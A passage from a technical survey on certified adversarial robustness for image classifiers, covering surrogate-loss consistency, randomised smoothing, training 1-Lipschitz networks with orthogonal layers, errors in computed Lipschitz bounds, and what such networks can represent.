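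The last row uses a loss that works. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a loss is consistent for robust error on every distribution exactly when some $a$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12\phi(a) + \tfrac12\phi(-a) < \phi(0).$$

The $\rho$-margin loss, $\min(1, \max(0, 1 - a/\rho))$, meets this condition. It is 1 at $a = 0$, but its values at $\rho$ and $-\rho$ average only 1/2, so committing to a label gives a lower average loss than an output of 0. The sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{a})$ fails the condition, but the shifted version $1/(1 + e^{a - \tau})$ with $\tau > 0$ meets it. However, these losses share some of the error count's difficulty. The $\rho$-margin loss is flat for $a < 0$, so a misclassified example contributes no gradient, and the slope of the shifted sigmoid shrinks quickly for badly misclassified examples.

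*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, if the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent for plain error is also consistent for robust error exactly when the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. Essentially unique means that if two labellings are optimal, so is every labelling that agrees with both wherever they agree. The threshold problem fails this condition because the thresholds 0.9 and 1.1 are both optimal, but the wavering labels, which differ from them only between 0.9 and 1.1, are not. For two equally likely classes on the real line with normal distributions of equal variance, uniqueness holds exactly when $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between the means. Characterizing the distributions with this property in general is still an open problem.

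Meunier and colleagues show that when zero robust error is attainable, every loss of this kind that is consistent for plain error is also consistent for robust error. Classes more than $2\varepsilon$ apart satisfy this condition. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) also relies on assumptions of this type for its positive results, and it finds no guarantee for many losses used in practice. If the classes in an image benchmark are that far apart, the convexity of the loss does not explain why its classifiers are fragile.

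### Averaging the labels over noise

Gaussian smoothing, the usual form of randomised smoothing, gives the labels a slope without replacing them by scores. It takes any label map $f$, adds normally distributed noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate of the input, and records how often each class wins:

$$G_k(x) = \mathbb P\bigl(f(x + \xi) = k\bigr).$$

The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the largest vote share $G_k(x)$. These shares change smoothly with $x$, even though $f$ jumps.

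For a threshold at $t$, the share of class 2 is $\Phi((x - t)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This share also has a slope in $t$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $t = 0.4$, the expected number of wrong votes on the six training inputs falls at a rate of about 1.7 per unit of $t$, whereas the plain error count does not change near that threshold.

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the share and multiplying by $\sigma$ gives $x - t$, the signed distance to the threshold. $H$, $10H$ and the ramp have the same labels, so smoothing turns all three into this score.

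For other label maps the result need not be a distance, but it is always 1-Lipschitz. Two papers prove this independently, *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), the second by Salman, Yang and colleagues. The slope of $G_k$ in a direction $u$ of length 1 is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\bigl[\mathbf 1[f(x + \xi) = k]\;\, \xi^\top u\bigr].$$

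Suppose the vote share $G_k$ is $p$. Among all label maps with this share, the slope of $G_k$ is greatest when class $k$ occupies exactly the half-space where $\xi^\top u$ is largest, and that slope is $\Phi'(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/\Phi'(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so by the chain rule $\Phi^{-1}(G_k)$ has slope at most $1/\sigma$.

The certificate is then the earlier one for scores that are Lipschitz separately, which divides the margin by 2. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, the prediction stays the same under every change $\delta$ with

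$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$. The vote shares are also Lipschitz, with constant $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, but using them without the transform would certify a radius of only 0.50 here and never more than $1.25\sigma$, however one-sided the vote.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter first proved this radius by a different argument in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), and showed that it is the largest that can be certified from the vote shares alone. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes no labels and the radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

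### What smoothing costs

Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so they have to be estimated from random samples. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one image took them 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

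If 90% of the 100,000 votes agree, allowing for sampling error reduces the radius in the example from 0.64 to about 0.63. The effect is greater for very stable predictions. Even if all the votes agree, the lower bound on the share is $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, so no certified radius can exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

Predicting without a certificate takes less computation, but the procedure sometimes returns no prediction because the vote is too close. This happened for 12% of ImageNet images with 100 samples per image, and for 1% with 10,000 samples.

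A larger $\sigma$ allows larger certified radii but erases detail. On the real line, if one class occupies only an interval narrower than about $1.35\sigma$, it never gets more than half the votes, so a two-class smoothed classifier never predicts it. The noise is also far larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 28, compared with a certified radius of 0.64 in the example. Ordinary training doesn't include images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues train the underlying network on noisy images.

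That training still uses a surrogate loss. The formula for the slope of $G_k$ requires only labels. Salman and colleagues tried using it to find adversarial examples, but the attack was weak. They suspect that the estimates vary too much, and a rough calculation supports this. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 0.5$ and an evenly split vote, the true gradient's length is at most 0.8, but a single sample's contribution typically has length about 80. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient takes roughly 10,000 samples.

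Salman and colleagues therefore replace each label with the probabilities that the network calculates from its scores, and average those over the noise. Multiplying the scores by a larger factor first would bring these probabilities closer to the labels but make the optimisation harder. The final certificate still uses the votes, so it holds however the network was trained.

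## How is a network kept at Lipschitz constant 1 during training?

Researchers limit each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1, which keeps the whole network's constant at or below 1 because it is at most the product of the layers' constants. They can add a penalty to the loss, compute each weight matrix with a formula whose result always meets the limit, or update the weights only within the set of orthogonal matrices. Penalties meet the limit only approximately. The other two methods meet it exactly in theory, but truncated series, rounding and programming errors can still make the true constant larger than the one used in the certificate.

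### One layer at a time

Training methods cannot track the exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network, so they constrain each weight matrix separately. Because the product bound is loose, the certified radius may then be much smaller than the network's true constant would allow. In the earlier example, two layers with constant 3 together multiply both coordinates by only 1.5. Dividing each layer by 3 makes both 1-Lipschitz, but together they multiply both coordinates by 1/6. The certificate still assumes a constant of 1, so the certified radius is six times too small.

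Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste, because a product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal:

$$(W_2W_1)^\top W_2W_1 = W_1^\top (W_2^\top W_2) W_1 = W_1^\top W_1 = I.$$

The product bound is then exact at any depth. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives this as the reason orthogonal matrices are so important for 1-Lipschitz networks. The bound stays exact with nonlinear functions between square layers if those functions preserve the lengths of small changes, as the absolute value does away from zero.

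### Gradients that fade

Training also sends gradients backwards through the layers. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a linear layer's output, the gradient with respect to its input is $W^\top g$. When $W$ is 1-Lipschitz, this is never longer than $g$ and is often shorter. If every layer keeps 80% of the length, only about 1% is left after 20 layers and the first layers hardly learn, a problem called gradient attenuation. A 1-Lipschitz network can't compensate with larger weights as an ordinary network can.

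A square orthogonal layer $W$ keeps the gradient $g$ from shrinking during backpropagation, since $\|W^\top g\| = \|g\|$. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve the length of every input, but if its rows are orthonormal, then $WW^\top = I$ and it still preserves the length of every backpropagated gradient.

Nonlinear functions can also shrink the gradient. A ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. If half the units are off and the gradient is spread evenly across the units, its length is multiplied by $\sqrt{1/2}$ at each layer, which leaves about 3% after ten layers. Most 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use functions that preserve gradient length, such as MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs.

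It is less clear how much attenuation hurts in practice. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), Prach, Brau and colleagues trained networks with seven kinds of layer, three of which can shrink gradients, and found no evidence that these three suffered from it. This may be because all three become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, as Hu and colleagues report.

### Penalties

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty for every weight matrix to the loss:

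$$R(W) = \frac\beta2\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when $W^\top W = I$. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on it, with both $\beta$ and the step size equal to 1/2, is one step of an older algorithm, the Björck iteration:

$$W \leftarrow W\left(I + \tfrac12\,(I - W^\top W)\right).$$

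The step leaves the singular directions of $W$ unchanged and replaces each singular value $\sigma$ by $\sigma(3 - \sigma^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. If a value is $1 - e$ with small $e$, the next error is about $1.5e^2$, so convergence is very fast near 1. Small values converge slowly because they grow by a factor of only about 1.5 per step, and a value of zero stays at zero. Values above $\sqrt5$ move away from 1, so one first rescales $W$ until its largest singular value is at most 1.

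The penalty competes with the classification loss, and reducing that loss can move $W$ away from orthogonality. There is time for only a few orthogonalization steps after each update, so the result is only approximately orthogonal. Small errors multiply with depth. If each of ten layers has a constant of 1.05, the product bound is 1.63. Dividing the margin by this bound, computed after training, still gives a valid certificate, but the network is no longer 1-Lipschitz.

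Other methods, such as Leino and colleagues', penalise the computed constant itself. LiResNet, a later residual network, also does this by estimating each block's constant with the power method and penalising the product of these estimates.

### Layers that meet the limit by construction

In a reparameterised layer, gradient descent updates a free matrix $\theta$, and the layer applies the matrix $W = \Phi(\theta)$ to its input. The function $\Phi$ guarantees that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for every $\theta$, so an ordinary optimiser works unchanged. Each training step must compute $\Phi$ and its derivatives, but after training one can usually store $W$.

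The simplest choice is spectral normalisation, $\Phi(\theta) = \theta/\|\theta\|_2$. It sets the largest singular value to 1 but leaves the ratios between singular values unchanged, so the example with the factor 1/6 can still occur.

Two other formulas produce orthogonal matrices. Both start from $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top = -A$. The Cayley transform is

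$$W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

Its transpose is $(I - A)^{-1}(I + A)$. All these factors commute, so they cancel in $W^\top W$ and leave $I$. The second formula is the matrix exponential,

$$W = \exp(A) = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2!} + \frac{A^3}{3!} + \cdots,$$

whose transpose is $\exp(-A)$, its inverse. In the plane, $A$ has zeros on the diagonal and $-t$ and $t$ off it, and the exponential is a rotation by $t$ radians. The Cayley transform of the same matrix is a rotation by $2\arctan t$ in the other direction.

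The block reflector, or BRO, is a newer formula from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. It uses a tall matrix $V$ with $m$ rows and $n < m$ independent columns:

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

The matrix $P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ projects every vector onto the space spanned by the columns of $V$. So $W = I - 2P$ flips the sign of the part of a vector inside that space and leaves the rest unchanged. Since $P^2 = P$ and $W$ is symmetric, $W^\top W = I - 4P + 4P^2 = I$. For example, if $V$ has the single column $(1, 1)$, $W$ turns $(a, b)$ into $(-b, -a)$.

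The formula inverts only an $n \times n$ matrix and needs no iterative approximation. But one such layer can only be a reflection, so it cannot represent most rotations. Several layers in a row can, because every orthogonal matrix is a product of reflections. If $V$ were square, $W$ would always equal $-I$, and the layer could learn nothing.

AOL, short for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, settles for a constant of at most 1. It multiplies column $i$ of a free matrix $\theta$ by

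$$d_i = \Bigl(\sum_j |G_{ij}|\Bigr)^{-1/2}, \qquad G = \theta^\top\theta.$$

To see why this is enough, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the $d_i$ and take any vector $x$. Since $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$,

$$\|\theta D x\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,d_i x_i\, d_j x_j \le \sum_{i,j} |G_{ij}|\,\frac{d_i^2x_i^2 + d_j^2x_j^2}{2} = \sum_i d_i^2x_i^2 \sum_j |G_{ij}| = \|x\|^2.$$

If the columns are at right angles, the factors scale each column to length 1, and the layer preserves all lengths. Otherwise, the layer shrinks vectors in some directions. For example, if the columns are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41.

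The convex potential layer (CPL) contains its own nonlinear function and adds a correction to its input:

$$x \mapsto x - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^\top \sigma(\theta x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU. Its slope is always between 0 and 1, so when the input changes by $v$, the output of $\sigma$ changes by $S\theta v$ for some diagonal matrix $S$ with entries between 0 and 1. The layer's output therefore changes by

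$$\left(I - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^\top S\theta\right)v.$$

The eigenvalues of $\theta^\top S\theta/\|\theta\|_2^2$ are between 0 and 1, so those of the matrix in brackets are between $-1$ and 1, and the change is no longer than $v$. In one dimension, with $\theta = 1$ and $b = 0$, the layer computes $-|x|$, which loses no length. A related layer, SLL, replaces the norm $\|\theta\|_2$ with scaling factors like those of AOL, which avoids estimating a norm.

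### Convolutions

Most image classifiers use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image. A convolution is linear, but its full matrix has 65,536 rows and columns for 64 channels (values per pixel) on a 32 by 32 grid.

Making the kernel orthogonal does not guarantee that the convolution has Lipschitz constant 1, because copies of the kernel overlap. For example, a one-dimensional convolution with the kernel $(0.6, 0.8)$, a vector of length 1, turns an input of all 1s into an output of all 1.4s, stretching it by 40%.

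Some methods build a suitable kernel or work directly with one. AOL computes its scaling factors from overlaps between shifted copies of the kernel. BCOP, a layer from Li, Haque and colleagues, makes $2k - 1$ small matrices orthogonal with the Björck iteration and combines them into a $k \times k$ kernel. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) replaces the powers of $A$ in the exponential series with repeated convolutions. It applies the series to each input, so the result cannot be stored and reused.

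Other methods use the Fourier transform, which splits an image into frequencies. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution with $c$ channels multiplies the channel values at each frequency by a separate $c \times c$ matrix. The transform preserves lengths up to a fixed factor, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when all these matrices are. The kernel $(0.6, 0.8)$ does not give an orthogonal convolution, because it multiplies different frequencies by factors with absolute values between 0.2 and 1.4. The Cayley, LOT and BRO layers each apply their formula at every frequency; LOT's is $\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$. On a 32 by 32 grid, this means 1,024 matrices per layer.

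### Moving along the orthogonal matrices

The third approach gives up the free matrix and trains the orthogonal matrix $X$ itself. An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, so LipNeXt's optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points away from it. With $\nabla\mathcal L$ for the gradient with respect to $X$, the part that remains is

$$XA, \qquad A = \tfrac12\left(X^\top\nabla\mathcal L - (\nabla\mathcal L)^\top X\right).$$

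This is still not enough. In the plane, if $A$ has entries $\pm1$ and the step size is 0.1, the straight step $X - 0.1\,XA$ lengthens every vector by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, and 100 such steps lengthen it by 64%. The optimiser therefore follows the curve of orthogonal matrices,

$$X \leftarrow X\exp(-\eta A).$$

Since $A$ is skew-symmetric, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with $X$. Hu and colleagues combine this update with Adam.

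Computing an exact matrix exponential at every step would take too much computation, but large networks train with small step sizes, so the matrix in the exponential, $B = -\eta A$, is small. When its Frobenius norm is below 0.05, the optimiser uses only $I + B + B^2/2$. It adds the cubic term for norms up to 0.25 and also the fourth-power term for norms up to 1, and computes the full exponential above 1. SOC also truncates the exponential series, but its matrix is not a small update, so it needs more terms.

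In a plane where the rotation angle is $t$, the shortest series stretches a vector by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + t^4/4}$. For $t = 0.05$ this is less than one part in a million, but a thousand such steps could add up to almost 0.1%. The optimiser therefore replaces $X$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the training data. This matrix is $UV^\top$, where $X = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition. Without this correction, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

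The optimiser also uses Lookahead, which regularly moves the weights halfway back to where they were several steps earlier. Averaging the current and earlier matrices would break orthogonality. For instance, the average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector by 29%. LipNeXt instead adds up the updates $B$ since the earlier point and applies half of their sum, which in this example gives an eighth of a turn.

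Brau and colleagues know of no way to make such updates directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt avoids the problem by replacing convolutions with shifts. Each block computes

$$Z = \sigma\bigl(M R^\top \mathcal S(R(X + p)) + b\bigr).$$

Here $X$ stands for the image features, $p$ for learned values that mark each position, and $R$ and $M$ for orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel. The shift $\mathcal S$ moves one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the rest in place. It only rearranges numbers, so it preserves lengths. The function $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. Information spreads one pixel further with each block, so a deep network can still detect large patterns.

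The same paper motivates the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The printed proof has a gap, because its last steps use only that the squared entries sum to 1 and that the entries sum to 1 or $-1$. The kernel $(2/3, 2/3, -1/3)$ meets both conditions with three non-zero entries, and on a ring of three pixels it does preserve all lengths.

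The theorem holds when the image is at least $2k - 1$ pixels wide and high, as it is in practice. To preserve length, the kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. If a copy is shifted so that its first non-zero entry lies on the kernel's last one, their dot product is a single product of two non-zero numbers, so it cannot be zero. The first and last non-zero entries must therefore be the same entry.

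### What the constraint costs

Prach and colleagues compared seven layers using the same architecture, loss and limits on training time. The table lists the leading terms in each layer's number of multiplications, for $b$ images of $s \times s$ pixels with $c$ channels and a $k \times k$ kernel. A standard convolution takes $C = bs^2c^2k^2$ multiplications, and $t$ is the number of inner iterations, which differs between methods.

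| Layer | Work on the images | Extra work on the weights in training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $C$ | none |
| AOL | $C$ | $c^3k^4$ |
| BCOP | $C$ | $c^3kt + c^3k^3$ |
| CPL | $2C$ | $s^2c^2k^2$ |
| SLL | $2C$ | $c^3k^4$ |
| SOC | $Ct$ | $c^2k^2t$ |
| Cayley | $bs^2c^2$ | $s^2c^3$ |
| LOT | $bs^2c^2$ | $4s^2c^3t$ |

Doubling the number of channels multiplies a $c^2$ term by four and a $c^3$ term by eight. For Cayley and LOT, the extra work also grows with the area of the image. In the measurements, CPL trained slightly more slowly than a standard convolution, and SOC took about three times as long. BCOP, Cayley and LOT took much longer, and the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of memory. After training, AOL and BCOP ran as fast as a standard convolution.

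Prach and colleagues recommended CPL overall, SOC where computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP where predictions must be fast. Those recommendations predate BRO and LipNeXt. Lai and colleagues found that BRO needs much less training time and memory than LOT and predicts faster than SOC.

Hu and colleagues then timed ImageNet training on a machine with eight H100 processors. BRONet, a network of BRO layers with 86 million weights, took 10.5 minutes per pass through the data. LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes with a billion weights and 17.8 minutes with two billion. LiResNet took 5.3 minutes, but with only 51 million weights. LipNeXt is fast for its size partly because it trains stably in bfloat16, a fast 16-bit number format. LiResNet's calculations sometimes overflowed in that format, and BRONet needs complex numbers for its Fourier transforms.

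Certification remains fast on larger tasks. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built 1-Lipschitz networks that label every pixel of a street scene. These networks certify a 1,024 by 1,024 image in about 0.1 seconds, while randomised smoothing took about 600 times as long to produce comparable certificates.

### When the computed constant is wrong

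A certificate requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but the power method approaches a matrix's norm from below. For example, if a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.95, and the starting vector is an equal mixture of the two singular directions, the estimate after five steps is 0.987. Dividing the weights of each of 20 layers by such an estimate can leave the network with a constant as large as 1.30, so a certificate that assumes a constant of 1 can be 30% too large. If the starting vector is at right angles to the direction of greatest stretch, the method may never converge to the norm.

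Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces a matrix $M_0$ repeatedly by $M_{i+1} = M_i^\top M_i$, which squares every singular value, and after $n$ steps returns

$$\|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the largest singular value, so the result is always an upper bound on that value. For the same matrix, the successive bounds are 1.38, 1.16, 1.07, 1.02, 1.006 and 1.0006.

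Programming errors can do far more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the software that Leino and colleagues had published. To avoid dividing by zero, its power method divided each vector by its length plus $10^{-9}$. For layers with very small weights, the added number is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimated norm is too low.

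To exploit this, they trained an ordinary, non-robust network on MNIST. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the scores essentially unchanged. The software reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so at most 13% of the predictions were truly robust. A second error made the software certify, at every radius, any input with equal scores for all classes, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary.

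Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement based on Gram iteration and exact fractions, and used a program verifier to prove that its code never certifies a prediction that is not robust. On networks trained normally with Leino and colleagues' method, the two programs give nearly the same certified robust accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.3, it was 95.40% with the verified program, 0.01 points lower than with the original, and the difference on CIFAR-10 was 0.22 points. So the errors do not discredit the training method, but they matter when someone else supplies the weights. The exact arithmetic is slow, taking 17 minutes to compute the constants for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. The program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

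Most of the constructions above have no such proof. Lai and colleagues found that the iteration inside LOT can fail to produce an orthogonal layer, for example when the weights are initialized in a common way. They also warn about the error from truncating SOC's series. This error should be tiny after training, when implementations use twelve terms, because it is then a few billionths if the matrix has norm 1. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, provides automatic tests for all its layers, which can reveal mistakes like these but cannot rule them out.

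Even the verified program assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Actual networks round after every operation, and a rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump by a fixed amount between two arbitrarily close inputs. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates from the verified program on all three networks from the earlier study. With standard 32-bit numbers, these occurred only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit numbers, they occurred at radii between 0.0004 and 0.009, still well below the usual 0.14 on CIFAR-10. A search at the usual radii found no false certificate for any test image.

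Someone who controls the weights can again change this. Murray added a bias of a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect from the scores. Near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the signal. The certificates hardly changed, because biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But at radius 0.3, the search found false certificates for 24 of the 9,549 certified test images. In a CIFAR-10 network changed in the same way, 7.9% of the certificates at the usual radius were false.

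Murray's method bounds the rounding error over all inputs within the radius and certifies a prediction only if its margin is large enough to cover this error as well. It also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions. The method rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it reduced certified robust accuracy only slightly on all the networks tested except the CIFAR-10 one.

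## What can such a network represent?

Networks whose layers are all 1-Lipschitz can approximate the distance map $H$ to any accuracy. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, November 2026) proved this for the simplest design, ReLU layers whose weight matrices have no singular value above 1. The theorem does not bound how large the network must be. It also depends on the Euclidean norm, and in the $\ell_\infty$ norm the same design fails on very simple problems.

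### Why ReLU layers lose slope

Inside each class, the distance map has slope 1 almost everywhere, so a network can match it exactly only if every layer passes gradients on at full length. The simplest test case is $|x|$, the distance to 0 on the real line. A ReLU network can compute it as

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

A network with one hidden ReLU layer can compute $|x|$ by mapping $x$ to $(x, -x)$, applying ReLU to each entry, and adding the results. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$. Dividing each by $\sqrt2$ makes the layers 1-Lipschitz, but the network then computes $|x|/2$. No network with one hidden ReLU layer can compute a steeper multiple of $|x|$ when its weight matrices have norm at most 1.

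Extra layers cannot make the match exact. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) considers networks whose weight matrices have norm at most 1 and whose activation function is 1-Lipschitz, never decreases and acts on each unit separately. It shows that such a network is linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU that is off blocks its share of the gradient, so every ReLU that affects the output would have to be on for all inputs, and it would then pass its input through unchanged.

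### Sorting keeps the slope

Anil and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two it is MaxMin, which turns $(a, b)$ into $(\max(a,b), \min(a,b))$. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of every gradient. It also gives $|x|$ exactly:

$$x \;\mapsto\; \left(\tfrac{x}{\sqrt2}, -\tfrac{x}{\sqrt2}\right) \;\mapsto\; \left(\tfrac{|x|}{\sqrt2}, -\tfrac{|x|}{\sqrt2}\right) \;\mapsto\; |x|.$$

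The last step subtracts the second number from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$. Both weight matrices now have norm 1.

MaxMin folds the plane along the line $a = b$. Taking the absolute value of one coordinate also folds the plane, and a rotation turns one fold into the other, so the two activation functions are equally expressive under the Euclidean constraint.

To measure the difference in practice, Anil and colleagues trained networks to approximate cones in many dimensions. A cone is the distance to a single point, so it resembles a piece of the distance map. They trained each network to maximize the difference between its average outputs on two sets of points. They chose the sets so that the best 1-Lipschitz function is the cone, which scores exactly 1. FullSort in the table sorts the whole layer as one group.

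| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More depth helped the ReLU networks only slightly. FullSort did best here, but Anil and colleagues report that it is often harder to train than MaxMin. The two can represent the same functions if the MaxMin network is deep enough, since repeated comparisons of pairs can sort any list.

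### Max, min and two points

The next question is whether sorting networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz score. A family of networks is called dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions if, for every such function and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some network in the family stays within $\varepsilon$ of it on a given closed and bounded set. Anil and colleagues show that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions with a single output is dense if it meets two conditions:

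- if $f$ and $g$ belong to the family, so do $\max(f, g)$ and $\min(f, g)$;
- for any two points $x$ and $y$ and any two values that differ by at most $\|x - y\|$, some function in the family takes these values at $x$ and $y$.

To see why, let $f$ be the target and fix a point $x$. For every other point $y$, choose a function in the family that agrees with $f$ at both $x$ and $y$. By continuity, this function stays above $f - \varepsilon$ in some neighbourhood of $y$. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the whole set, and the maximum of the corresponding functions is above $f - \varepsilon$ everywhere and equals $f$ at $x$. This maximum is therefore below $f + \varepsilon$ in some neighbourhood of $x$. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods of points $x$ also cover the set, and the minimum of the corresponding maxima is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere.

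MaxMin networks meet both conditions. A linear function with slope at most 1 can take the two required values. Running the networks for $f$ and $g$ side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs gives the maximum and minimum of $f$ and $g$.

Placing the two networks side by side can break the norm constraint, because both read the same input and stacking two matrices of norm 1 can give a matrix of norm $\sqrt2$. Anil and colleagues avoid this by requiring each row of the first matrix to have length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of later matrices to add up to at most 1. Every unit is then a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, however many units there are. In practice, people mostly train orthogonal matrices instead. Anil and colleagues left open whether MaxMin networks with a limit on the singular values are also dense, although they had found no 1-Lipschitz function that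 such networks could not approximate.

### ReLU networks after all

Residual layers can sort even with ReLUs. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* uses the layer

$$x \mapsto x - 2w\max(0, w^\top x), \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1, 1)^\top,$$

which is a convex potential layer without a bias. It leaves $(3, 1)$ unchanged and turns $(1, 3)$ into $(3, 1)$, so it is MaxMin. Every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear ones, so networks of these layers can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of this kind with a single output exactly.

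The first version of this theorem does not limit the norm of the first layer, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz but one cannot verify this from its layers. A second version limits the norm of every layer and needs only $d + 3$ units per layer for $d$ inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. The network keeps a copy of the input in $d$ of the units and uses the other three to compute one linear piece at a time and update the running maximum and minimum. The number of layers grows with the number of pieces.

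Goujon then showed that neither sorting nor residual layers are necessary. The theorem about $|x|$ rules out only an exact match, and a deep ReLU network can still get arbitrarily close by spreading the unavoidable loss of slope over many small steps.

The construction starts from finitely many sample inputs $x_i$ and their target outputs $y_i$. It first extends each input to the pair $(x_i, 0)$ and aims for $(0, y_i)$. After $k$ of $J$ steps, the pair is

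$$c^k\left(\cos(k\theta)\,x_i,\; \sin(k\theta)\,y_i\right), \qquad \theta = \frac{\pi}{2J}, \quad c = \cos\theta.$$

For $|x|$, the samples $-1$, $0$ and $1$ start on a horizontal line. The outer two spiral upwards from opposite sides and meet near $(0, 1)$, while the middle one does not move.

Each step is a proximal map. When such a map turns the difference between two points through an angle $\theta$, it shrinks the difference to at most $\cos\theta$ times its original length. A single 90-degree turn would therefore shrink it to zero. Splitting the 90 degrees into $J$ equal turns preserves at most a fraction $\cos(\pi/2J)^J$ of the length, which is 0.50 for two steps, 0.88 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

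A chain of projections onto half-spaces approximates each step. A projection onto a half-space leaves points inside it where they are and moves all other points to the nearest point on its boundary. One ReLU layer between two rotations computes this projection exactly, because $\min(t, \beta) = \beta - \max(0, \beta - t)$. All these layers are 1-Lipschitz, so later layers never amplify the errors of earlier ones. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz too, so if it is accurate on a dense enough set of samples, it is also accurate between them.

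The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem. The proof doesn't give a practical method, though, because the number of samples needed to cover all possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixel values in each image.

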